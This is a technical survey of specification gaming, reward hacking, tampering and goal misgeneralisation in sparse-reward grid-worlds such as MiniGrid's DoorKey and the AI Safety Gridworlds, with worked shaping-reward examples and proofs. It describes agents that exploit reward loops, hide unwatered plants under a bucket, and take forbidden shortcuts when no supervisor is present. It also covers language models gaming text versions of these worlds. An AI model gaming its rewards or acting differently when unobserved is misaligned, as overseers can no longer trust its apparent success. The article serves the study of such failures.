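# Specification gaming and over-optimisation of rewards in sparse-reward grid-worlds

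## MiniGrid tasks, rare rewards and the signals that train and judge an agent

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a reward as its designer wrote it but fails to do what the designer wanted. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Over-optimisation is a closely related failure in which the agent keeps improving on a proxy, or stand-in for the real objective, after its performance on the real objective has stopped improving and begun to decline. Researchers study both failures in language models, robots, video games and grid-worlds, which are small simulated worlds of cells where an agent moves and acts in discrete steps. Many grid-worlds are small enough for a computer to list every state, so researchers can work out the best possible behaviour and compare it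 with what the agent learned.

Most of the tasks discussed here have a sparse reward, which is zero on almost every step and typically arrives only when the agent finishes the task. Agents learn slowly or not at all from such a reward, so designers add other rewards. These added rewards cause most of the problems, because an agent can often collect them without doing the task.

### States, actions and returns

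The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent takes an action a in the current state s, receives the reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

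A policy, written π(a | s), is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each situation. One attempt at the task, from the start until the agent finishes or runs out of time, is an episode, and the return of an episode is the sum of its rewards with later ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives on the hundredth step adds only about 0.37 to the return. The learning algorithm searches for a policy with the highest expected return, and any policy that attains this maximum is optimal. Many of the grid-world experiments use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which runs the current policy for a batch of steps and then raises the probability of the actions that turned out better than expected.

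### MiniGrid and the DoorKey task

MiniGrid is a software library of grid-worlds that began at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, mainly as a tool for graduate students. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes each world as a rectangle of tiles, each either empty or occupied by an object such as a wall, a key or a goal. By default, nothing moves at random. The agent has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens doors) and done.

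The agent usually sees only a 7×7 square of cells, mostly in front of it, and walls and closed doors block its view. Each visible cell is encoded as three numbers, for the object's type, colour and state (a door may be open, closed or locked). The agent also receives the direction it is facing and a short mission text. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues class these tasks as *partially observable* Markov decision processes because different situations can look identical to the agent. Such processes extend the definition above with a set of observations and a function from states to observations.

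The running example is DoorKey, in which a wall with a locked door divides the world into two rooms. The agent must find a key in the room where it starts, pick it up, open the door with it and walk to a green goal square in the other room. The positions of the wall, door, key, agent and goal vary between episodes, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes for the 8×8 version. The mission text is "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal".

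The documentation, Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, gives the reward for success as

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit)

and the reward for failure as 0. Picking up the key earns nothing, and neither does opening the door. The documentation page leaves the step limit unstated, but Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025), in *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, report a default of 640 for the 8×8 version, which works out at ten steps per cell. An agent that finishes in 20 steps therefore earns 0.972, one that takes 200 steps earns 0.719, and one that arrives on the last permitted step still earns 0.1. Quadros and colleagues themselves raised the limit to 896, and under that limit the same 200-step walk earns 0.799. Average rewards from studies with different limits are for this reason not directly comparable, even when the agents behave identically.

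The formula also depends on the number of steps taken, which the agent cannot see in the grid, so strictly speaking the reward is not a function of the visible state. *Topological Experience Replay* (2022) treats this as a defect and replaces the formula with −1 on every ordinary step and a large positive reward at the goal. Other experimenters give a fixed reward of 1 for success. The "MiniGrid reward" therefore varies somewhat between papers.

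Four other MiniGrid tasks come up repeatedly:

- **FourRooms**: the agent must reach a goal square somewhere in four connected rooms, with its own starting place and the goal both random.
- **KeyCorridor**: the agent must pick up a ball behind a locked door, and the key lies in a random room, according to Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor*.
- **LavaGap**: the agent must pass through a gap in a strip of lava to reach the goal. Stepping into lava ends the episode with zero reward, as *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains.
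- **RedBlueDoors**: the agent must open a red door and then a blue one, in that order.

### Why a learner seldom meets the reward

An untrained policy acts more or less at random, so to earn any reward in DoorKey it has to produce the whole chain of events by luck. If the shortest solution in some layout takes 20 actions, the chance of drawing exactly that sequence from seven equally likely actions is one in 7²⁰, or about one in 80,000 trillion. The agent's actual chance of reaching the goal is much higher, since it has 640 steps and many roundabout routes also work. But the chain is still easily broken, because the agent has to be facing the key when it happens to pick up, and holding the key and facing the door when it happens to toggle.

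A random agent's results on Unlock, a shorter task, give some idea of how likely it is to solve DoorKey. Unlock ends as soon as the agent opens the door, without DoorKey's final walk to the goal. *From Actions to Words* (2025) reports that a uniformly random agent had a success rate of 0.00 on Unlock and an average episode length of 70 steps.

When every episode in a batch ends with a return of zero, PPO cannot distinguish useful actions from useless ones. An episode in which the agent picks up the key gets the same return as one in which it spins on the spot. More practice helps only by raising the chance of a lucky success.

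*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) formalises how hard it is to find a rare reward in worlds without randomness. With A actions and T steps per episode, there are Aᵀ possible action sequences. If exactly one leads to a reward, any algorithm must in the worst case try about half of them to have an even chance of finding it, which takes roughly T × Aᵀ/2 steps. Real benchmarks are usually easier. In about two thirds of the 155 that the paper tabulates, which include 33 MiniGrid worlds, an agent could act optimally by taking whichever action would give the best average result if all later actions were random.

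That finding led to a measure called the effective horizon, H. It is roughly the number of steps an algorithm must plan ahead exhaustively before random play from that point on is good enough to rank its options. A simple planning algorithm then needs about T² × Aᴴ steps of experience. If only one sequence earns a reward, H is about as large as T, so the algorithm saves nothing over trying every sequence. But H stays small, however long the episode, when every correct action earns a reward. Adding rewards can therefore make a task of the first kind more like the second, which exponentially reduces the experience needed.

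The measure predicts the benefit of added rewards moderately well. Laidlaw and colleagues built 77 versions of their MiniGrid worlds with added rewards and compared the predicted change in learning time with the actual change. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, another common algorithm. The comparison covers only the worlds that the algorithm solved both with and without the additions, so it leaves out the cases where extra reward matters most, those in which the agent otherwise learns nothing.

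Whether a reward is too rare to learn from also depends on how long the agent trains. Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, trained PPO for 20.48 million steps with the task's own reward alone. It learned the 8×8 DoorKey in eight runs out of ten but failed on the 16×16 version in all ten. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained PPO for 3,000 episodes, which is at most 1.9 million steps under the default episode limit. Without added rewards, that agent succeeded on the 8×8 task only 2.3% of the time. The two experiments differ in other ways too, so training length may not explain the whole gap. PPO can solve DoorKey without added rewards, but the training it needs rises steeply with the size of the grid, and added rewards are mostly an attempt to reduce that training.

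### The intended goal, the evaluation signal and the training reward

Three things in these experiments are easily confused under the name "the reward". The *intended goal* is what the designer wants the agent to do, whether or not any number measures it. The *evaluation signal* is the score the designer uses to judge the trained agent. The *training reward* is the total reward that the learning algorithm maximises, including anything the designer has added to the task's own reward.

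In DoorKey the intended goal is presumably something like this: put down in any layout, the agent should use the key, get through the door and reach the green square without dawdling. For an evaluation signal, Wang and colleagues use the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal, while Villalobos-Arias and colleagues use the average of the task's own reward per episode. The training reward can be something else again. Quadros and colleagues train on a weighted sum:

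training reward = task reward + β₁ × novelty bonus + β₂ × language-model score

Here the novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching surprising states, the last term is a language model's rating of how much the new state helps with the mission, and the designer sets the weights β₁ and β₂.

Even a simple evaluation signal like success rate can fail to measure the intended skill. MiniGrid's DoorKey task rewards the agent for reaching the green square and doesn't check that it used the key. Normally the agent needs the key to get past the wall, but if a faulty layout left a gap, an agent could reach a success rate of 100% without touching the key. A more common problem is the choice of test layouts. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) runs DoorKey both on a fixed map and on maps that change every episode. An agent that has memorised one route will score perfectly on the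 fixed map, which is little evidence that it can find a key anywhere else. Success rate also ignores time, so an agent that takes 600 steps scores the same as one that takes 20.

Discounting can make the training objective and the evaluation signal rank agents differently, even without an added bonus. For example, suppose two hypothetical agents attempt the 8×8 DoorKey task with the default limit of 640 steps and γ = 0.99. The steady agent always succeeds in 200 steps. The hasty agent succeeds in 20 steps in 60% of episodes and wanders until time runs out in the rest.

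| | Success rate | Average task reward, undiscounted | Average discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 100% | 0.719 | 0.097 |
| Hasty agent | 60% | 0.583 | 0.482 |

The steady agent has a far higher success rate and a higher undiscounted reward. But the hasty agent's discounted return, which is what the algorithm maximises, is about five times as high. The discount causes this reversal, because it shrinks a reward on the 200th step to less than a seventh of its value. The reward formula itself takes off only about a quarter of a point for 180 extra steps.

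Laidlaw and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in MiniGrid because PPO and DQN performed significantly worse there without discounting. Designers who choose this value generally do not care about speed as much as it implies, but it still changes which behaviour counts as better. When the agent can see the whole layout, the shortest route to the goal ranks first in all three columns, and the rankings differ only among agents that fall short of it. However, training often produces such agents.

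Added rewards can widen the gap between training reward and success rate. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) describes a version of DoorKey that pays 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door and 1 for reaching the goal. It also pays 0.01 for each cell the agent moves closer to its next target and deducts 0.01 for each cell it moves away. An agent that fetches the key, unlocks the door and then stands in the doorway collects at least 0.6 per episode, with a success rate of zero. Someone watching only the training reward would see it rise from zero to 0.6 and might reasonably conclude that the agent was making progress. In a sense it is, and this design does not reward it for stopping at the door, because reaching the goal pays a further 1. Other designs do reward stopping early, and whether an added reward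 changes the best policy depends on its exact form.

The AI Safety Gridworlds, a suite that DeepMind researchers built to study such failures, make the separation explicit by scoring the agent with a performance function that it never sees. Theoretical papers assume a *true reward*, a function that expresses the intended goal completely, but no experiment has access to one. When an experimenter reports that the true score fell while the proxy rose, the score that fell was an evaluation signal, which measures the goal only as well as the success rate or average reward behind it.

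## What counts as specification gaming, and what only looks like it

Specification gaming is usually defined as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", a definition from *Specification gaming* by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020). In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over so that its bottom face pointed upwards, instead of stacking it.

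In this definition, the specification includes the training environment as well as the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the reward is flawed from cases where the environment leaves open a way round the task, because they need different fixes. If a DoorKey designer gave a reward every time the agent picked up the key, an agent could repeatedly drop the key and pick it up again, and the designer would have to rewrite the reward. If a faulty layout left a gap in the wall, the designer would fix the layout. The boundary is fuzzy, according to the paper, because reward and environment define the task together. For example, the designer could instead deal with the gap by rewarding only agents that had opened the door.

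### Hackable proxies

Theorists ask how a proxy can disagree with the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *hackable* if some change of policy, from π to π′, raises the expected return under the proxy and lowers it under the true reward:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Suppose that in DoorKey the true reward is 1 for reaching the goal and the proxy reward is 1 for opening the door. One policy opens the door in 60% of episodes and always reaches the goal afterwards. Another opens it in 90% of episodes but reaches the goal in only half of those. Ignoring discounting, the proxy is hackable because switching from the first policy to the second raises the expected proxy return from 0.6 to 0.9 but lowers the expected true return from 0.6 to 0.45.

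A proxy obviously cannot be hacked if it is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return, or if it ranks all policies in exactly the same order as the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that every other proxy is hackable, whatever the environment's transition rule, when the agent may use any stochastic policy (one that chooses actions according to probabilities).

The reason is that return is a weighted sum. A policy's occupancy measure, μ(s, a), is the discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state, and the return is

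J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × μ(s, a)

summed over all states and actions. A policy is therefore a point in a space of frequencies, and a reward function is a slope laid over that space, as flat as a tilted board. Now imagine two boards tilted in different directions over the same floor. From any spot away from the edge, some small step leads up one board and down the other. No such step exists only if both boards tilt the same way or one of them is level. Stochastic policies guarantee that the step is available, because small changes in the action probabilities can move the point in every direction that the world's transitions allow.

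The theorem still applies if we consider only policies with close to the best return, or only almost deterministic policies, because both sets leave room for small steps in every direction.

A finite set of policies, by contrast, consists of separate points, and there may be no switch from one policy to another that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that a non-trivial, unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists for such a set, provided that at least two of its policies have different occupancy measures. Such a proxy can be found by starting with the true reward and changing it gradually until two policies are about to swap places in the ranking. At that point the two policies tie, so the proxy no longer distinguishes between them, but it has not reversed the order of any policies.

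Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot has to choose a definite list of rooms, because a list with more of the rewarded rooms is never worse overall. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together.

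Even the two-room proxy fails when policies can be random. A robot that cleans only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 under both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy return but halves the true return. PPO trains stochastic policies, so its users can't rely much on the finite result.

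However, the theorem concerns whether hacking could happen, and Skalse and colleagues point out that a hackable proxy need not lead to it. They make no assumption about the path that training takes. Their definition is also symmetric, so it counts pairs in which some elaborate behaviour has low proxy return and very high true return. They say an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, and they accept that the definition is arguably too strict.

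Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a looser definition. They start from a base policy, some reasonable behaviour that the designer has in mind. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits, which excludes cases such as a "proxy" that is the true reward with its sign reversed. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. An experimenter can measure everything in this definition, given some stand-in for the true reward. However, whether a policy counts as reward hacking depends on the choice of base policy. If the base policy is poor, an agent that exploits the proxy but still earns slightly more true reward than the base policy doesn't count as hacking.

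### Tests for failed exploration, tampering and welcome surprises

An agent that never finds the goal can settle into odd behaviour that looks like specification gaming. To check, an experimenter can script the intended behaviour, run it in the same environment and compare the discounted training reward that the script and the agent earn. If the script earns more, the agent failed to find or learn the intended behaviour. If the script earns the same or less, the reward is misspecified.

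In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the AI Safety Gridworlds to text and trained small language models on them by reinforcement learning. In one task, the agent must cross an island to a goal worth 50 points without entering the water, and it loses 1 point per step. The smaller models learned to walk straight into the water, which ends the episode. By the test, this is a failure to explore rather than specification gaming, because walking to the goal earns about 45 points and drowning quickly earns less than zero. It can look like gaming because the models lost fewer points than they would have by wandering about. Çağatan and Zhao suspect that the models mistook water for the goal, since both end the episode.

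Tampering means the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward, for example with a sensor or the memory that stores the score. Krakovna and colleagues note that designers usually assume an agent cannot do this. The assumption holds inside a sealed simulation, but in the real world every reward function runs on a physical computer. A designer can test for tampering by keeping a second copy of the reward function out of the agent's reach, feeding it the actual state of the world and comparing its output with the reward the agent received. In ordinary gaming the two match, because the reward function does reward the unwanted behaviour. If the received reward is higher, the agent has probably tampered.

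Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the line between them "somewhat imprecise". A designer could include the sensors' state in the world state and write a reward that penalises touching them, so that the reward covers tampering like any other behaviour. The distinction doesn't arise in an ordinary MiniGrid task, because none of the agent's seven actions can alter the reward code.

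Designers welcome some surprising solutions. Krakovna and colleagues cite Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished human experts and helped to win the game, which was what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum with the flipped Lego block and admit that there is no objective way to tell the two apart. The best available test is for the designer to choose an evaluation signal before training, then watch a recording of the agent without seeing its reward and say whether they would be happy for it to carry on like that.

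Designers can disagree about whether the same behaviour is specification gaming. When the DoorKey agent walks through a gap in the wall, someone who only wants it to reach the green square can accept that, but someone studying whether agents learn to use keys can't. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a researcher who is only comparing learning algorithms may even welcome a loophole, because exploiting it shows that the algorithm is good at finding reward.

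### Goal misgeneralisation

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct, but the agent has learned to pursue something that coincided with it during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is for reaching a coin, and always placed the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

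Unlike gaming agents, which score well on the reward as written, these agents scored badly. Experimenters can therefore test for this failure by keeping the reward function fixed, changing the layout so that the two possible goals are in different places, and seeing where the agent goes. The agent must also get there competently, because one that blunders about has lost its skills, which is a different failure.

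To measure that difference, Langosco and colleagues used a 20×20 grid-world. They compared two explanations of a path. One was that an agent was heading for some particular cell, with occasional random moves. The other was that a simple mechanism was reacting to whatever type of cell lay in front of it. They then scripted four kinds of path:

| Scripted path | Probability that it is goal-directed |
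|---|---|
| Shortest route to the usual goal | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the usual goal after the goal has moved | 0.9999 |
| Random moves, until the path happens to cross a memorised route | 0.0674 |
| Shortest route to the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |

The method correctly classified misgeneralisation (the second row) as purposeful and the memorised route as a loss of skill. But the experiment involved no learning, so it validates the measurement and provides little evidence about how often real training goes wrong. According to the paper, the calculation also soon becomes intractable in larger worlds.

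More recently, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents in three grid-world mazes and systematically varied how many training levels separated the intended goal from a rival one. In one maze, a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese that usually lies in the top left corner. Under standard training, about 10% of levels had to put the cheese elsewhere before the agent learned to seek the cheese and not the corner. The share was also about 10% in a maze with keys and chests, and about 1% in a maze where the rival goal was a dish.

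They also proved why rare exceptions can fail to correct the agent. The proof assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training stops once the average return is within ε of the best possible. If the share of levels that separate the two goals is no larger than ε, an agent that ignores the cheese in all of them loses at most ε on average, so it can still meet the stopping condition. A nearly perfect training reward is therefore weak evidence about what the agent is pursuing. They propose training more often on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. In the corner maze this worked with only 1% of such levels, but in the keys-and-chests maze one version did worse than standard training because it estimated the shortfall badly.

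Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train agents on one goal and then on another in 8×8 mazes, with 3 million steps per stage. Each goal was an object with a particular colour and shape. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object the agent reached first. A simple ranking of the objects predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs. So the agents behaved as if they had fairly consistent preferences, although they had never had to choose between such objects during training.

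Agents also still favoured features of the object from the first stage, even when the second stage had not rewarded those features. Designers sometimes add a temporary reward, say for picking up keys, and remove it once the agent has learned the task. If the result carries over, such an agent might go on seeking keys that are no longer rewarded. By the test above, that would be misgeneralisation, even though the designer's added reward had caused it.

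### The boat race and the tomato bucket

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced grid-worlds for cases where it is hard to say whether behaviour counts as specification gaming. Each world has a reward function R, from which the agent learns, and a hidden performance function R*, which measures how well the agent did what the designers wanted. Leike and colleagues call a problem a specification problem if the two functions differ. If they are identical, the difficulty has another source, such as a test layout that differs from the training one.

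In one specification problem, a box blocks the agent's way to the goal, and the performance function deducts points if the agent pushes the box somewhere it can't be moved back from. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) calculates that pushing the box straight down earns a reward of 45 and a performance score of 35, while the detour earns 43 on both. An agent that maximises reward therefore loses 8 points of performance to gain 2 of reward.

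Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. In the box world, the boat race, the tomato world and a world with an absent supervisor, both learned to collect high reward while scoring poorly on performance. In the supervisor world, they took a forbidden short cut whenever no supervisor was there to punish them. The researchers ran 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, so the results show that successful reward-maximisers exploit these loopholes, but not how often an arbitrary run would.

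The boat race takes place on a ring of eight cells in which arrow tiles alternate with plain ones. Entering an arrow tile clockwise adds 3 to the reward, each step subtracts 1, and the designers want the agent to complete laps. An agent driving laps from a plain cell receives +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on, but so does an agent that repeatedly steps onto one arrow tile and back off. Both baseline agents learned this back-and-forth movement.

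Since the scripted laps earn no more than the back-and-forth, the exploration test shows that the fault is in the reward. The agent scores well on that reward in the world where it trained, which rules out misgeneralisation, and a second copy of the reward function would give the same score. No designer who wanted a race would accept the result. It is therefore specification gaming, though a mild case, because both behaviours earn the same reward. In practice, equal reward is enough for the agent to end up going back and forth. An agent that drives laps but occasionally bumps into a wall earns less than one that goes back and forth flawlessly, and flawless back-and-forth is probably easier to learn because it involves only two cells.

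Çağatan and Zhao interpret the same behaviour differently. Their trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters settled on going back and forth, which earned a reward of about 22 in 50 steps and a performance score near zero. They call this an exploration failure, because the models never tried driving laps. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that drove laps without any training on the task, earned a reward of only 24.07, with a performance score of 48.42. Going back and forth perfectly and driving laps perfectly both earn 25. Even if the trained models had found laps, the reward would barely have favoured laps over going back and forth, so better exploration alone would not have fixed the problem.

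They also describe an untrained model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, as exploiting the boat race, although its average reward was −19.94. An agent that scores so badly on the reward as written isn't gaming it. When they told this model to complete laps, its reward rose to 6.82 and its performance rose from −9.06 to 21.96, which suggests that it had scored badly partly because it hadn't been told the task.

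In the tomato world, the agent waters plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of plants that *look* watered. One cell holds a bucket, and if the agent puts it over its head, every plant looks watered. The agent then receives the maximum reward while the plants dry out. It earns more this way than by watering, because watering can't keep every plant wet all the time.

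Whether this is tampering depends on where the designer draws the boundary of the reward function. If the function is "the number of wet plants" and the agent's observations are the sensor, the bucket corrupts the sensor, and a second copy of the function given the real state of the plants would return a lower reward. If the function is "the number of plants that look wet", a second copy would return the same high reward, and the case is ordinary gaming. The program is identical in both cases, so Skalse and colleagues are right to complain of imprecision.

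Leike and colleagues ask how the agent could know that the bucket isn't a clever solution, such as a switch for a sprinkler that waters everything. It can't tell from the reward alone, but an experimenter can by counting wet plants. A sprinkler would raise the performance score along with the reward, and the designer would presumably welcome it, whereas the bucket lowers the score. In a version that Laidlaw and colleagues ran, a policy trained on the proxy had a true reward of 2.35, compared with 5.86 for the base policy and 8.54 for a policy trained directly on the true reward. This counts as reward hacking by their definition too.

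### Testing an intention that nobody wrote down

All these verdicts depend on what the designer intended, and a critic may object that an intention has no definite content until someone writes it down. A designer who could write it down completely could use it as the reward, but if they can't, it seems unreasonable to say that the agent violated it. Leike and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that it is unfair to judge an agent by a function it never sees. They reply that such situations are likely to arise in real applications, and that designers want agents to follow the spirit of an objective and not just its letter.

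A more practical reply is that the designer needs only an evaluation signal, chosen in advance and kept out of training, rather than a complete statement. An accusation of gaming could then turn out to be false, since the plants might have been wet after all. The signal also doesn't have to be easy to learn from. Success rate in DoorKey is nearly useless for training because it is so sparse, but it is a good check on an agent trained with a different signal.

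The held-out signal is also only a proxy. One of the AI Safety Gridworlds contains a tile that may switch the agent off, and the designers want an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption. Leike and colleagues say that their performance function for this world is an imperfect approximation, which can break if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted. Çağatan and Zhao later found that Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27, about the maximum, even though its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect and walked into it on purpose.

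Laidlaw and colleagues encountered the same problem in a language-model experiment that used a large learned model of human preferences as the "true" reward. They did not train on it directly because they had found that a policy could hack it too with enough optimisation.

A held-out signal is useful despite its errors because agents haven't been trained to exploit them. It becomes less reliable each time an experimenter uses it to choose between runs or tune settings, since choosing the best of many agents is also a form of optimisation.

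## When a shaping bonus changes the best policy and when it cannot

A shaping reward is an extra reward that a designer adds to the task's own reward to speed up learning. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They gave it a shaping reward for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It collected the reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and was not punished on the rest.

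### Loops that earn more than the task

The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduce the bicycle problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. The step into the goal earns 100, every other step earns −1, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 to every forward step except the one into the goal. Each of those forward steps now earns 2, while a backward step still earns −1. Riding straight to the goal earns 106 in total. Rocking forwards and backwards earns only 1 per round trip, but the agent can repeat it until it has earned more than 106.

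The same thing can happen wherever an agent can return to a state it has left and the bonuses around the loop add up to more than zero. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, mention a soccer robot that earned a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. If a loop takes n steps and its bonuses have a discounted sum of C, repeating it forever is worth

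C + γⁿC + γ²ⁿC + … = C / (1 − γⁿ)

Repeating the loop adds reward if C is positive, but it changes the best policy only if the total return from looping exceeds the return from completing the task.

Suppose a designer adds 0.2 to the DoorKey reward each time the agent picks up the key. The agent can stand still and alternately pick the key up and drop it. It then earns the bonus on every second step, and with γ = 0.99 the loop is worth

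0.2 × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 0.2 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 10

Finishing the task earns at most 1, and a 20-step solution has a discounted value of about 0.80. The default limit of 640 steps barely changes the loop's value, because discounting shrinks the late pickups to nearly nothing. Without discounting, the 320 pickups that fit into an episode would add up to 64. Reducing the bonus doesn't help if it stays above about 0.02 per pickup, because the loop is then still worth more than finishing could ever be.

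A bonus for moving forward seems safer because each payment is so small. If the agent earns a bonus b on a share p of its steps, then over T steps it collects roughly

b × p × (1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

or simply b × p × T without discounting. The share depends on the layout and on what exactly the designer pays for. If the bonus is for choosing the forward action, the agent can push against a wall and earn it on every step. If the bonus is for actually entering a new cell, the agent must sometimes turn. Pacing up and down a row of six cells takes five moves and two turns each way, and circling a 2×2 block takes one turn for every move. With a bonus of 0.01, the values work out as follows:

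| Behaviour | Share of steps that earn the bonus | Limit 100, γ = 0.99 | Limit 640, γ = 0.99 | Limit 640, no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing against a wall | 1 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 6.40 |
| Pacing a row of six cells | 5/7 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 4.57 |
| Circling a 2×2 block | 1/2 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 3.20 |
| Finishing in 20 steps, 13 of them forward | 13/20 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.10 |

The same bonus is therefore harmless with a limit of 100 steps and discounting, but with a limit of 640 it makes pushing against a wall better than finishing. Pacing is still slightly worse than finishing at that limit, but doubling the bonus to 0.02 makes pacing better, worth 1.43 compared with 1.04 for finishing.

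Without discounting, all three ways of wasting time earn more than a prompt finish. The best policy is then to pace for about 600 steps and reach the goal just before time runs out, which also earns the task reward. An experimenter who looked only at the success rate would see nothing wrong. However, a MiniGrid agent cannot observe how much time is left, so a learned version of this policy would probably often miss the deadline. Small repeated rewards that outweigh the reward for finishing are known as reward flooding, a fault that recurs in reward code written by language models.

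### Bonuses based on a potential

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of bonus in 1999 that cannot create profitable loops. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, which gives each state a number, usually a higher one for states that look closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping gives the agent a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential Φ and a penalty for moving back. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this with direct shaping, which gives the agent Φ itself as a bonus at every step. Under direct shaping, an agent can collect extra reward by staying where Φ is high, whereas potential-based shaping rewards only increases in Φ.

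The proof that such a bonus leaves the best policy alone takes only a few lines. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the discounted bonuses for an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) occurs with a plus sign in the first bracket and with a minus sign in the second. Every other intermediate term cancels in the same way, so only the two ends are left. If the potential is zero in the state where the episode ends, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) disappears. If the episode never ends, that term shrinks towards zero as N grows, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ has an upper and a lower limit. In both cases

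return with the bonus = return without the bonus − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence the state in which it starts, so the bonus lowers the expected return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Klassen points out that the bonus therefore preserves nearly optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

If the task's own reward is the true reward, adding a potential-based bonus to it therefore gives one of the rare proxies that are unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. The proof depends only on the states the agent passes through, not on what it can see, so it still holds under MiniGrid's limited view.

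Suppose Φ is 0.2 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. Picking up the key then gives a bonus of 0.99 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.198. Dropping it on the next step gives −0.2, which is −0.198 after one step of discounting, so picking it up and dropping it earns exactly zero in total. Each step spent carrying the key gives 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.002. When the agent reaches the goal with the key, the potential falls to zero and the bonus is −0.2. The discounted bonuses sum to zero over the whole episode, but the agent receives the positive one early, when it does something useful.

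The proof can also be done state by state, which is closer to the way many learning algorithms work. Let Q(s, a) be the best return the agent can get after taking action a in state s. With the bonus, this return becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action remains the best.

### What the converse rules out

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a bonus cannot be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any Φ, then for some transition rule and task reward, no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. Potential-based bonuses are therefore the only ones that leave the best policy unchanged in every task.

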